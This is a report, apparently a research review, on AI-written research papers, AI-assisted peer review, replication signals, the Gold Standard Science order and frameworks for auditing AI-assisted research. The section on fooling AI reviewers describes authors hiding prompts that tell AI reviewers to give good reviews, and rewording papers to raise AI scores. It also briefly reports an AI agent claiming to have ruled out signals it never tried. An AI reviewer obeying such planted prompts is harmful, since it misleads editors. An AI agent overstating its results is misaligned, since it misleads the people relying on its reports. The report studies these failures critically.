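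The records also expose agents to scrutiny that human researchers rarely face. Readers of a human team's paper seldom see its logs or abandoned runs, and often can't get even the data. The official judge found mismatches between paper and code in most of the agents' submissions, but nobody has applied the same criteria to human papers with access to the full working folder. The nearest comparison is a cruder test from psychology, in which a program called statcheck recalculated papers' p-values from their other printed statistics and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers.

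## Automated review that scores papers for rigour

Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time to judge each AI-written paper. Journals and conferences can't give every submission that much attention, and many were short of reviewers before AI systems began to write papers. The philosopher Carole Lee reports that the rates at which academics accepted and completed requests to review fell below 50% between 2013 and 2016. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) points out that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the work unpaid. Hullman describes the fear of a "review death spiral", in which overwhelmed reviewers judge papers less reliably, so authors find it worthwhile to submit weak papers in bulk, and reviewers have even more to read.

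Developers have responded with AI tools that look for signs of rigour. The research that Hullman surveyed covers several kinds of check:

- For reproducibility, a tool obtains the authors' data and code, rebuilds the computing environment and reruns the analysis.
- For traceability, it tries to link each conclusion to the figure, table or output that supports it.
- For robustness, it repeats the analysis with other reasonable choices, such as different control variables, and records how often the result survives.
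- For preregistration, it looks for a filed analysis plan.

Other tools rate a paper's novelty or search for related work it fails to cite. Some are much cruder, like a model Lee mentions that predicts reviewers' scores from features such as word frequencies, readability and formatting.

### The AAAI pilot

The largest trial so far took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the process. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how the organisers gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system worked as follows:

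1. It made five separate passes through the paper, looking for faults in the story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related work.
2. It combined its findings into a draft review.
3. It searched the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, then revised it.
4. Another automated check looked for problems such as ethical concerns or a revealed author's name, and a person inspected the results.

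All the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. Each was labelled as AI-written and appeared beside at least two human reviews. The system gave no scores and didn't recommend acceptance or rejection.

In a survey of authors and committee members, 54% of those who answered about the AI reviews found them useful and 20% did not. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. But they thought the AI reviews focused more on minor issues and contained more technical errors of their own. Nearly half of the committee members who answered thought the AI review missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The survey drew 5,834 responses, but people chose whether to answer, so the respondents may not be typical.

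Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a language model had planted, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. A single prompt asking for a review caught 43% of the errors, and the full system caught 64%. The full system did best on correctness errors (76%) and worst on significance errors (45%). Its dedicated pass for significance had caught 53%, so some errors it found were missing from the final review.

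These figures limit how reassuring a clean review can be. The system missed 36% of the planted errors, so even if it never raised a false alarm, a clean review would be only about 2.8 times (1/0.36) as likely for a paper without such an error as for a paper with one. The ratio is lower if the system also reports errors in sound papers, which this test did not measure. Real errors may also be harder or easier to spot than planted ones. Catching 64% of planted errors for under a dollar is still useful, as long as nobody treats a clean review as approval of the paper.

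### Are human reviewers any better?

AI reviewers don't have to be very reliable to improve on the present system. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed that human reviewers often disagree. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list other failings that earlier studies have documented, including bias, long delays and missed major errors.

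King and Worthington also compared AI with unusually good human reviewers, experts whom a Harvard service had paid to write constructive reviews of draft papers. The authors rated most of these reviews highly. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same 124 papers. An OpenAI model and former editors of major journals compared the reviews without being told which were AI-written, and rated the AI reviews higher on every criterion. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources.

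An AI judge may prefer AI prose, so King and Worthington also tested human reviews that they had rewritten in the AI's style. But they did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers. The Harvard reviewers were also trying to help authors revise, whereas a conference has to decide which papers to accept. King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons, which had opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors preferred the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

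The case for automation is strongest for tedious checks that people tend to skip. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the company GPTZero found more than 50 hallucinated claims in submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Several human reviewers had missed them. Software can look up every reference in every submission, and an editor can confirm a suspected fake in a minute or two.

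Overall scores are less reliable. Voss also reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model gave the same score in all ten attempts for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, since one slightly different score counts as a failure. But a small difference could decide the outcome for a paper near the acceptance threshold.

### How authors can fool an AI reviewer

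Some authors have tried to instruct AI reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reported in November that such prompts had appeared in published papers. Publishers can search for these instructions, but authors don't need them to influence an AI reviewer.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that having a language model rewrite papers could significantly raise the scores AI reviewers gave them. They call this "paper laundering" because it changes the style but not the scientific results. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewording only the abstract was often enough to raise scores, even without knowing which model would review the paper or what prompt it would receive.

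*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that edits changing how an AI reviewer understood a submission raised scores far more than edits polishing its appearance. Edits that tried to answer specific criticisms in advance frequently backfired. This suggests that AI reviewers respond to more than elegant prose, but it should not reassure editors, because the underlying science was the same in every version.

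People may also give better marks to well-written papers, so these experiments don't show that human reviewers would resist the same edits. But an author can test many versions of a paper on an AI model before submitting, and can't do that with human referees. Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers agreed with one another too much. If most conferences used similar models, a paper that got an undeservedly high score at one would probably get one at the next.

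Journals can draw only limited conclusions from King and Worthington's comparison, because the authors in their study were seeking comments on drafts and had little reason to write for an AI reviewer. Authors whose careers depend on the reviewer's verdict would have reason to do so.

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to stop using AI-generated reviews until developers can show that the AI reviewers resist gaming and preserve a diversity of views. Hullman agrees that gaming is serious but thinks this condition is impossible to meet. She argues that any reviewer that relies on detectable signs of quality gives authors something to optimise. Optimising does less harm when it also improves the paper, as when an author removes fake references to satisfy a checker, than when an author only rewords an abstract to gain a point.

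### Integrity filtering and epistemic filtering

Hullman's argument applies even to a tool that detects its chosen signals perfectly. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Developers of AI reviewers choose signals that software can detect, and cite the science-reform movement as having established that these signals indicate good research.
2. A few signals are basic requirements, but meeting them does not make a paper right.
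3. Nobody has found a set of signals that good research always has and bad research always lacks.
4. Authors will put more effort into whatever the tools reward, and less into what the tools can't measure.
5. Developers should therefore explain what each signal indicates and which decision it should inform.

For the first step, Hullman collected 40 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science, and examined the 23 that connected a detectable signal with research quality. The developers generally offered evidence that their tools could detect a signal, but made bolder claims about its importance. She found the papers through AI-assisted search and by following citations, so they illustrate a pattern but don't measure how common it is.

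The second step rests on Hullman's distinction between two uses of a check. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what its authors present it as, including whether it contains plagiarism or fake references and whether the posted code produces the reported numbers. Epistemic filtering uses signals such as robustness or preregistration to judge how credible or valuable the research is. Hullman supports using AI for integrity filtering, but objects when developers move from that to epistemic filtering without defending the extra step.

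Hullman treats computational reproducibility as a basic requirement, but a study of confidential medical records can be correct even if outsiders can't rerun it. When a paper fails an integrity check, it is reasonable to ask the authors for an explanation, but rejecting their conclusion on that basis is sometimes a mistake.

### Why robust and replicable findings can be wrong

For the third step, Hullman discusses robustness, replicability and preregistration in turn. Her objections to requiring preregistration appeared earlier.

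Robustness tools often run a multiverse analysis, which applies every reasonable combination of analytical choices to one dataset. Someone chooses which analyses to include, so they are not a random sample of any population, and the share that agree is not the probability that the claim is true.

The study of the revision app shows how this can mislead. Suppose the data file records membership of the maths club, and a tool runs ten analyses with different control variables. Nine find that the app raises marks by about six points. The tenth, the only one that controls for club membership, finds no effect. The claim would count as 90% robust even though it is false. An analyst who knew the school would pay most attention to the tenth result.

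AI makes such collections of analyses much larger. Hullman cites a model of economics papers, which typically report about 50 robustness checks. In the model, a paper would need about 7,000 to keep the same rate of false discoveries, because AI has made analyses so easy to run. A reviewer would then have thousands of results and little theory for interpreting them.

A true finding can fail to replicate. If each study has only 30% power to detect a small but real effect, about seven in ten replications will miss it. A broad claim can also fail when a narrower version is correct, for example if a method improves accuracy on one kind of problem but not in general.

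Replicability is not sufficient either, since repeated studies can share a bias. Hullman points to simulations in which false effects replicated often because measurement error was much larger than sampling error. In machine learning, a model that benefits from data leakage may outperform other models in every repeat of the test. A reviewer who looked only at replication rates would prefer the leaky model's result to a small but real effect that replicates less often.

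The signals can still be useful. True claims may be much more likely than false ones to pass a check (a likelihood ratio well above 1), even if some true claims fail it and some false ones pass. Hullman's argument rules out treating a signal as a general test of quality, but it doesn't determine how informative a particular signal is in a particular field.

The fourth step draws on economists' work on incentives. When employers reward only the measurable part of a job, employees neglect the rest. Hullman expects researchers to spend less time developing better theories or deciding what to measure, because software can't easily score either. Promising ideas may also look bad at first. Copernicus's model of the solar system, for example, was simpler than its rival but initially less accurate.

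Many developers reply that their tools only raise flags and that people make the decisions. Hullman doubts that this is enough, since busy reviewers often over-rely on software output. She also asks why an average reviewer would know how to interpret a flag if the tool's developers can't say.

### Stating what a signal is for

Hullman therefore wants developers to publish a short specification for every signal. For a robustness score, hers runs roughly as follows:

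- **Target:** whether the paper's new technique really is better than earlier ones.
- **Signal:** the share of alternative analyses in which the result stays significant and points the same way.
- **Decision:** send papers with a low share to an expert, who may recommend rejection.
- **Assumption:** the analyses are all reasonable, address the same question, and agree more often when the claim is credible.
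- **Possible failures:** the analyses estimate different quantities, or share a faulty measurement.
- **Likely misreading:** reviewers treat the share as the probability that the claim is true.
- **Likely response from authors:** they avoid techniques whose benefits are uneven. Hullman thinks that such a filter might have discouraged early work on language models.

She also sets a higher standard for theoretical work, which is to show that the signal would improve decisions under a plausible model of how research results arise. In an appendix, she uses a statistical model fitted to the Open Science Collaboration's psychology studies to do this for two signals: whether the original result was statistically significant, and whether an exact replication succeeded.

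An ideal reviewer decides whether to flag each study, and wrongly flagging a study counts as much as wrongly passing one. In one version of the task, the reviewer should flag studies whose true effect is too small relative to the noise to give 80% power. In the other, it should flag studies that got the direction of the effect wrong. The table shows how often the reviewer decides correctly.

| Information available | Is the effect large enough relative to the noise? | Is the direction right? |
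|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Significance of the original result | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Outcome of the replication | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both signals | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Without any signals, the best policy for the first question is to flag every study, because only about 21% clear the cut-off. Using both signals raises the reviewer's accuracy by 13 percentage points. For the second question, the best policy is to flag nothing, and the signals do not improve accuracy.

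Even after a failed replication, the original direction is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose that 30 of 100 studies replicate and all 30 had the right direction. Since 78% of the 100 had the right direction, about 48 of the other 70 must have had it too, and a reviewer who flagged those 70 as having the wrong direction would be wrong more often than right. A failed replication lowers the probability that the direction is right from 78% to about 69%, which is not enough to justify flagging it as wrong.

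"Worthless" therefore applies only to this decision. If trusting a result in the wrong direction were much worse than flagging a sound one, as it might be for a medical treatment, a fall to 69% could matter. The good performance on the first question is also less impressive than it looks, because a large effect relative to the noise is what makes a study likely to replicate. The example still supports Hullman's main point that a signal has no value until someone specifies the decision.

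Developers could fill in Hullman's proposed specification as a formality, and readers might then trust the tool because it has one. Hullman accepts that a specification can't establish whether a signal is a good one, but it does give critics definite assumptions to challenge.

### Inference by false ascent

Even a well-specified measure can end up serving a purpose that its designers never tested. Lee uses the term "inference by false ascent", which she takes from earlier philosophers of science, for one way this happens:

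1. Someone designs a measure for a particular purpose.
2. People redescribe it as a measure of some broader quality.
3. They use it for other purposes that the broader description seems to cover, without checking that it works for them.

The journal impact factor, based on how often papers cite a journal's articles, was originally meant to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People later called it a measure of "scientific impact" and eventually used it to judge individual articles and their authors. A journal's average is a sensible basis for buying the journal, but it is a poor guide to any single article.

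Lee's main example is a set of models for predicting whether studies would replicate, which Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration had repeated. One model used a paper's text, another its statistics, and a third used both. On 317 other studies, the models were right 65% to 78% of the time. Predictions from markets and surveys of researchers had been right about 50% of the time in five other projects.

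To train the models, Yang and colleagues labelled each study as replicated or not, using the replication team's own verdict. The teams nearly always counted a replication as successful if it found a significant effect in the original direction. They judged that 39% of the replications had succeeded, while 68% of the effects were significant when the collaboration pooled the original and replication data.

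Yang and colleagues then described their models as predicting "replicability", and suggested that the models could improve confidence in findings. Lee objects to this last step. Some epidemiologists prefer the pooled measure for deciding how much confidence a claim deserves. That measure and the teams' verdicts must disagree about at least 29% of the studies (68% minus 39%), so a model that predicted the verdicts perfectly would be wrong about the pooled evidence at least that often.

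Yang and colleagues chose this label partly because it was available for every replication project, which gave them 413 studies in total. That is still tiny for machine learning, and critics have warned that small samples can exaggerate a model's accuracy. An accuracy of 65% may also be less informative than it sounds, because a rule that always predicted failure would have been right for 61% of the training studies.

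Repurposing a measure is sometimes justified. Lee acknowledges that someone could defend using the teams' verdicts as a guide to confidence by arguing that selective publication has biased the original studies and that nobody should pool them with the replications. She objects that the word "replicability" lets people skip this argument. She wants scientists to debate what each tool is for and test it for that purpose, instead of treating its output as an impartial ruling.

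### SCORE's search for an automatic score

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted a score that would help defence officials decide quickly how far to trust a social science finding. Social Science Space (2019), a news site, reported that DARPA's plan for the SCORE programme was to seek software that would assign confidence scores to social science claims with a reliability "equal to, or better than, the best current human expert methods".

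The programme eventually involved 865 researchers and claims from 3,900 papers. Apart from the results already described, the Center for Open Science reports these findings for subsets of the papers:

- In the reproducibility tests, analysts got precisely the original result for 54% of papers.
- For robustness, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original effect, but 74% reached the same conclusion. Another 24% found no clear effect, and 2% found the opposite.
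- Among 164 papers that researchers tried to replicate with new data, 49% succeeded by the usual standard. The new effects were on average less than half as large as the originals.

Success on one of the three measures did little to predict success on another, which made DARPA's hope for a single score less realistic. Other possible signs of credibility were no better as predictors. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports that their median correlation with the three measures, ignoring sign, was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

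People were fairly good at predicting which findings would replicate. Two methods of combining human forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time. None of the three automated methods was consistently effective, including one in which software agents traded in a simulated prediction market.

Those methods predate modern language models. In Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*, Brian Nosek describes a later competition that used SCORE's unpublished results. Language models did terribly in the first round but nearly matched the human forecasters in the second. They may well overtake people soon. Even then, they would be predicting whether a result will replicate, and SCORE's other findings suggest that replicability is only one consideration in deciding whether to believe a result.

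### The Gold Standard Science order

On 23 May 2025, while SCORE's researchers were still preparing these results, President Trump signed an executive order that made similar signs of credibility federal policy. *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) lists nine criteria. Science must be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative and interdisciplinary, sceptical of its own findings and assumptions, and designed so that evidence could refute its hypotheses. It must also undergo unbiased peer review, accept negative results as positive outcomes, and be free of conflicts of interest.

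The criteria apply to science that federal agencies produce or use in decisions. Each agency head chooses a senior appointee, usually a presidential one, to run the process for handling alleged violations. That process can lead to the "correction" of scientific information, and the appointee can refer employees for discipline. The appointee may consult officials with scientific expertise when setting up the process, but doesn't have to. Agencies must also review actions they took under the Biden administration against the new policy.

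Supporters see the Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order as a long-overdue answer to the replication crisis. In *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), the White House presents it as a way to rebuild public trust. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called it "a sea-change in national policy" in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. The National Association of Scholars, an advocacy group separate from the National Academy of Sciences, also endorsed the order and expects it to give agencies true knowledge about the natural world.

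They have a reasonable case. Federal rules impose costs on people who had no say in the research behind those rules. The order requires agencies to publish the data and models behind their most influential scientific information, with exceptions for reasons such as privacy and national security. Agencies must also explain their assumptions and protect staff who disagree. In this report's earlier cases, critics found errors mainly because they could see data and code, and the order could give them more of both.

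Critics worry about how officials could use the criteria. Nosek's organisation promotes several of the practices on the list, but its *COS Statement on "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order* (2025) called their use in the order counterproductive. Nosek told Brown that if findings had to meet every criterion, "almost no research will ever be used for decision making". SCORE found data available for only 24% of the papers it checked, so a strict demand for reproducibility would exclude most of them, including many whose findings are correct. Some evidence can never meet such a demand, since scientists who study the victims of a chemical spill, for example, can't repeat the spill.

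The order instructs agencies to weigh each piece of relevant evidence by its quality and relevance, taking account of study design, fitness for purpose, replicability and peer review. It does not tell them to discard every study that fails a criterion, so an official who followed it faithfully would still use the study of the spill. Ars Technica's *Trump’s “Gold Standard Science” is already wearing thin* (2025) found most of the wording reasonable but concluded that much depends on who implements it.

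In the bisphenol A dispute, the FDA set aside hundreds of academic studies mainly because they didn't follow its rules on Good Laboratory Practice, even though those rules also left room for such studies. The new criteria in the Restoring Gold Standard Science order leave even more to the official's discretion. Congress could see whether a dam's benefit-cost ratio exceeded one, but there is no agreed threshold for being "transparent" or "skeptical", so two appointees could reach opposite verdicts on the same study. In a *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025), members of Congress objected that the order "cloaks political interference in the language of pro-science reform".

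Nosek's main concern is that the order sets demanding standards for scientific evidence but none for intuition or ideology. He would accept a very high bar if officials applied it to every basis for a decision. Under the order, an official who rejects an imperfect study may instead rely on something with no evidence behind it.

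## Research frameworks that record every step and state their limits

The Gold Standard Science order lists qualities that research should have but doesn't specify how a team should document them. In 2026 several groups built frameworks to do this for research done with AI. These frameworks are sets of rules and software that record each step of a project and check its claims against the record. Most of the designers state what their checks can't establish. Stating these limits could keep a safeguard from creating unwarranted credibility, but only if readers notice them.

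### Sealed files and logged refusals

Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe the most thoroughly documented of these frameworks. They think that trying to detect AI-written text afterwards is a losing contest, because each better detector helps people learn to evade it. They prefer to build an audit trail while the work is going on, in five ways:

- The team seals each version. It saves every change in Git, software that keeps the earlier versions of a file. At fixed points it also lists the files with their hashes, short codes calculated from the contents. If someone later alters a file, its hash no longer matches.
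- Every reported number must lead back to a source that the team has registered by its hash or by a dated reference.
- Automated gates scan files before they leave the project and block any that appear to break the rules on disclosure. The gates log every refusal, and anyone who overrides one must record the reason.
- Nobody may approve a document that they produced. AI models from different companies review one another's work.
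- A script assembles the paper from the registered sources, so nobody types a number into the text by hand.

The script should prevent many of the misplaced numbers found in papers by AI research agents. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, and the file may have been wrong from the start.

### Twenty-one measures and their blind spots

Zhou and Yu tried the framework on a project of their own, a study of how two provinces' guidelines for science funding changed over the years. Before the project's main phase, they fixed 21 measures of how well they were following the rules. Each measure has a written "blind spot", which they publish next to the result. Four examples:

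| Measure | Result | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Registered claims with evidence attached | 167 of 167 | The evidence may be irrelevant or insufficient |
| Characters of source text with a record of who or what wrote them | 88,598 of 88,598 | The team filled in the record itself |
| Rulings on text that the disclosure gate flagged | 234 false alarms, 0 genuine problems | There is no independent standard for what counts as genuine |
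| Attempts by someone outside the production team to rebuild the results | 1, which succeeded with deviations | One attempt is too few to give a rate |

The check in the first row tested whether each claim had evidence attached, not whether that evidence was sufficient. In a separate audit of 30 of the 167 claims, only 10 had sufficient evidence. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Every claim passed the first check whether or not its evidence was sufficient, so passing had a likelihood ratio of 1 and could not help readers decide which claims to believe.

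Zhou and Yu also report two measures as undefined instead of a flattering 100%. Both concern whether outsiders can regenerate the finished text from its sources, and the project had not yet registered any finished text to test.

In another episode, the team prepared a packet of claims for a person to re-examine. The packet passed every automated comparison with its source, but some of its cards had unfilled placeholders where the evidence should have been. Nobody could have judged the claims from those cards, so the team withdrew the packet.

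### A preregistered test that halted the project

The funding study had a preregistered test for its main claim, with a rule for what to do if the test failed. It went as follows:

1. The team sealed the test and the rule before anyone working on the project had read the data for the final years.
2. A program compared the results with a baseline that those people had never seen.
3. The program returned "No-Go".
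4. The team withdrew the claim, stopped the work and went back to revising its plan.

This is good evidence that the commitment constrained the people who made it. In the retracted psychology paper, the researchers had chosen their main outcome after seeing the data. A sealed rule makes that much harder to do unnoticed. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, similarly asks teams to decide in advance when they would restrict or switch off the AI.

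But the halt doesn't show that the test was well designed. Zhou and Yu publish only its yes-or-no outcome, and a badly designed test could also have stopped the project. The stopping rule was also part of the funding study, not the framework, so ordinary preregistration might have had the same effect.

Zhou and Yu make no claim about whether their framework made the research better or faster, because they had no control group. They say their most serious limitation is that the same team ran the project and measured it. They also label all the measurements provisional. In their summary, they offer a package that outsiders can use to recompute the main measures, but they had not yet deposited it when they released the paper.

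### Auditing the translation

Zhou and Yu's framework is mainly about where a claim came from. Eigner and colleagues focus on whether a check tested the claim as written. Their framework has four parts: software that checks the results, a fidelity audit, four points where a person must decide, and a "dialog report" of which decisions came from the person and which from the AI.

The fidelity audit compares what the tool ran (the artefact) with what the author asserted (the claim). Its main steps are:

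1. Freeze the claim in the author's own words and list every reading of any ambiguous part. After this, nobody may replace it with an easier claim unless the responsible person approves.
2. Give the auditor, which may be an AI system, only the frozen claim, the source and the final artefacts. This keeps the reasoning of whoever wrote the artefacts from counting as evidence.
3. Translate each artefact literally back into ordinary language. If the code tries only two values, the back-translation must say that it covers two values.
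4. Change one condition, number or piece of data and run the check again. If it still passes when it should fail, it wasn't using that detail.
5. Log every mismatch and propose a verdict.

There are five possible verdicts. "Faithful" means the audit found no difference from the claim. "Proof changed" means the claim holds, but by a different argument from the author's. "Statement changed" means the artefact answers a different question. "Undecided" covers claims whose fidelity nobody can establish, and "not proven" covers faithful attempts that failed. If several verdicts apply, "statement changed" takes priority, because readers would mistake the artefact for an answer to the original question.

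Eigner and colleagues illustrate the tool stage with two claims. One is that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Lean and the Wolfram Language both proved it. MATLAB at first could not, so the AI system rewrote n as 6k + r and had MATLAB check the six remainders, from 0 to 5. Those cases cover every n, but the explanation of why they do appeared only in a code comment, which MATLAB can't check. The back-translation flagged this step. A perturbation test could replace 6 with 7. The check should then fail, because n = 2 gives 6, which 7 doesn't divide.

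The other claim, mentioned earlier, is that the largest value is 0.37, which is true only if the number is rounded. The software flagged the ambiguity before any tool ran, and a published rule required it to test both readings. Without the rule, an AI system could have tested only the rounded reading and reported success.

However, Eigner and colleagues did not run the fidelity audit or the dialog report on this example, and they have not measured how many mismatches the audit catches. In their current version, the same AI system writes the artefacts, the back-translations and the audit, so it could misread a claim in the same way each time. They suggest having a different model or a person repeat some of the audits. Even a reliable verdict of "faithful" would not show that the chosen method was appropriate.

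### Admitting a claim only within its evidence

*RESEARCHLOOP* (Xia and Wang, 2026) restricts what a paper may assert. It keeps a ledger of every claim a project might make and marks each one as, for example, planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted. The evidence required depends on the kind of claim. A written specification is enough for "the protocol records file hashes", but "ResearchLoop reduces unsupported claims" requires controlled runs, a fixed baseline and an audit. The second claim stayed blocked until Xia and Wang had run a controlled study. They then admitted it only for the results of an automated audit, and did not claim that human reviewers would agree.

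This rule targets a common fault. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, for example, an AI agent ruled out signals it had never tried. Under ResearchLoop, it should have claimed only that the signals it tried had failed. But the software can't enforce this by itself, because its gates mostly check that files exist. The published gate for claims about effectiveness requires three files, including one with the audit's results. As written, the gate would pass even if those results contradicted the claim, so a person still has to read them and set the claim's scope.

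In the controlled study, AI agents wrote reports on 16 software-research tasks, three times each. With ResearchLoop, the share of unsupported claims fell from about 13% to about 5%. A claim counted as supported if it referred directly to a file, table, metric or computation in the project, so a wrong conclusion with a reference would count. ResearchLoop also tells agents to tie claims to evidence, which made some improvement on this measure almost guaranteed. Comparing the tasks one by one gave p-values of about 0.08. In an earlier test with 225 runs, the evidence gate had no effect on the quality of claims. The ledger records that failure, so readers can at least see that it came before the favourable result.

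A smaller experiment on scientific programming is more persuasive, because it measured whether the code passed a benchmark's official tests. The agent solved 7 of 50 steps without ResearchLoop and 24 with it. But each condition had only one run, and the extra instructions may have helped by making the agent work more carefully, whether or not anyone kept records. The experiment also tested code, not research conclusions.

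Xia and Wang also report that their final package passed 159 of 159 checks, including checks of file checksums and PDF formatting as well as the numbers. Such a total can easily look like evidence for the findings. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) recommends that papers on AI agents never put test counts in the same column as task success.

An error elsewhere in the report illustrates the difference. In a mathematics test, ResearchLoop solved 20 of 30 problems, including every problem that the baseline solved. That leaves ten that neither solved, but the report gives the number as seven. Xia and Wang had kept this result out of their ledger of admitted claims, so the gates did not cover it.

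### What a passing verdict leaves open

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) presents ARATest, which checks whether a paper's evidence supports its sentences. An AI agent first writes a declaration of what to compare, in which cases and with what tolerance. Fixed code with no AI model then returns one of three verdicts: holds, violated or inconclusive.

One paper, for example, reported that a method trained a language model 8.4 times faster than a rival, but its table gave training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. Its authors confirmed the error, and another paper's authors confirmed a similar one.

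ARATest reached a verdict on only 40 of 243 claims, of which 32 held and eight were violated. Four of the eight violations came from mistakes in converting the papers into a testable form, such as swapping two column headings. In a separate test that assumed correct declarations, ARATest found all 553 errors planted in tables, while two LLM judges found 342 and 319.

A violation is stronger evidence than a pass. One counterexample refutes a claim about every dataset, and ARATest saves it so that others can repeat the calculation. A pass covers only the cases that were checked. An author could write a declaration that leaves out the hard cases, and He and colleagues warn that a reviewer might not notice. "A passing verdict therefore does not certify a research claim," they write. ARATest can recommend marking a claim as refuted, but it never marks one as confirmed.

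A paper's tables can also be wrong. ARATest would presumably have passed the claim that a complex model predicted civil wars better than older ones, because the published scores supported it, even though the data behind those scores were faulty.

### Provenance as a basis for trust

Other proposals rely more on the record. *Inspectable AI for Science* (Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues, 2026) proposes that authors package their prompts, model settings, AI outputs and edits with the paper. It argues that the legitimacy of AI-assisted writing is "procedural rather than binary", so it depends on how authors document and limit the AI's role.

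They compare two ways of writing a literature review. A responsible author gives the AI system verified references and notes, checks the draft against the sources and keeps a record. A careless author asks for a complete review, barely checks it and keeps no record. These authors differ in both checking and record-keeping, but checking is what removes invented references. A perfect log of an unchecked draft would let others inspect its mistakes but would not remove them.

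The sample record also includes a statement that the authors verified every claim and reference, but readers have to take this on trust unless they inspect the supporting files. Binkyte and colleagues mainly ask whether authors used AI responsibly, which such records can help show. They accept that only a study with people could establish whether the records help reviewers or make the work more trustworthy.

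*AI for Auto-Research* lists provenance as one of four principles for building "trustworthy research collaborators". The other three are checks that run code or retrieve sources, human checkpoints, and disclosure of AI use. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) call provenance and quality assessment prerequisites for credible discovery. "Prerequisite" is the more defensible word, because investigators often need a record to find a fault, but someone still has to examine it. Their example is an autonomous materials laboratory that had to correct its claims of novelty and remove a compound that had leaked from its training data.

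In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) wants every AI-assisted paper to carry a provenance record but treats verification as a separate task. For some papers, journals would state that someone had rerun the computation. Lovén also warns that certificates lose their meaning unless someone audits their issuers. When researchers checked the articles with open-data badges in one journal issue, they could fully reproduce only one in fourteen.

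### Would a reader notice the limits?

The four main frameworks differ in how prominently their designers state the limits.

| Framework | What a good result supports | Where readers learn the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Yu | The team followed and recorded its procedure | In the opening summary and beside each measure |
| Eigner and colleagues | The tool checked the claim as stated | In the abstract, though readers learn that the audit was not run only at the end of the example |
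| Xia and Wang | The required evidence exists | In the main text, with the definition of "supported" in an appendix |
| He and colleagues | The sentence agrees with the evidence checked | In the introduction, and more bluntly in a late section on validity |

A careful reader of Zhou and Yu's paper will learn what their measures leave out, although the 21 blind spots are described in long, dense paragraphs. People who read a study produced with one of these frameworks are at greater risk of being misled, because they may see only the word "audited" or "faithful" and never open the paper that explains the framework's limits.

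Designers can reduce this risk by stating a safeguard's limits in the result itself. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a certificate for AI research agents that reports two separate decisions. "Core" concerns whether an agent's result qualifies for a certificate, and "Evidence" adds a randomised test of whether feedback from the agent's experiments helped it reach that result. In two trials on real data, the agents passed Core, but their Evidence results were inconclusive. Readers who see both decisions are less likely to mistake the Core pass for proof of a discovery.

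The case for detailed records is still strong. The records showed that two thirds of the sampled claims in the funding study lacked sufficient evidence, and preserved ResearchLoop's failed test. The sealed rule also made a team give up a claim it had hoped to publish.

It is less clear that the records take little work to keep. Zhou and Yu argue that AI systems can now do much of the clerical work that used to discourage researchers, but they call this a hypothesis, and their own cost data are incomplete. Xia and Wang report that writing the instructions for a task took less than five minutes. But Zhou and Yu needed seven rounds of review before they could start their official observation period. Two of their project's scripts also overwrote an encryption key, which left a sealed file permanently unreadable.

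Elaborate procedures may impress readers regardless of what their designers say about them. Hashes, ledgers and independent reviewers look rigorous, and a frank list of weaknesses can make authors seem even more trustworthy. Zhou and Yu present the halt as their strongest evidence for the framework, but it mainly shows that they kept a promise. Only experiments with readers can establish whether such details make them too confident.

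### A study that would test the frameworks

Researchers could test whether a framework improves research by randomly assigning projects to use the full framework, a short checklist or their normal methods. The checklist group matters because Xia and Wang concede that simpler tools might be enough for some projects.

The organisers would choose questions whose answers they knew and the researchers didn't, and include traps such as leaked data. Experts who didn't know which group had produced a paper would then count its wrong conclusions. They should also count the correct conclusions that each group missed, because a strict framework could reduce errors simply by making researchers claim less, and agents using ResearchLoop did make fewer claims.

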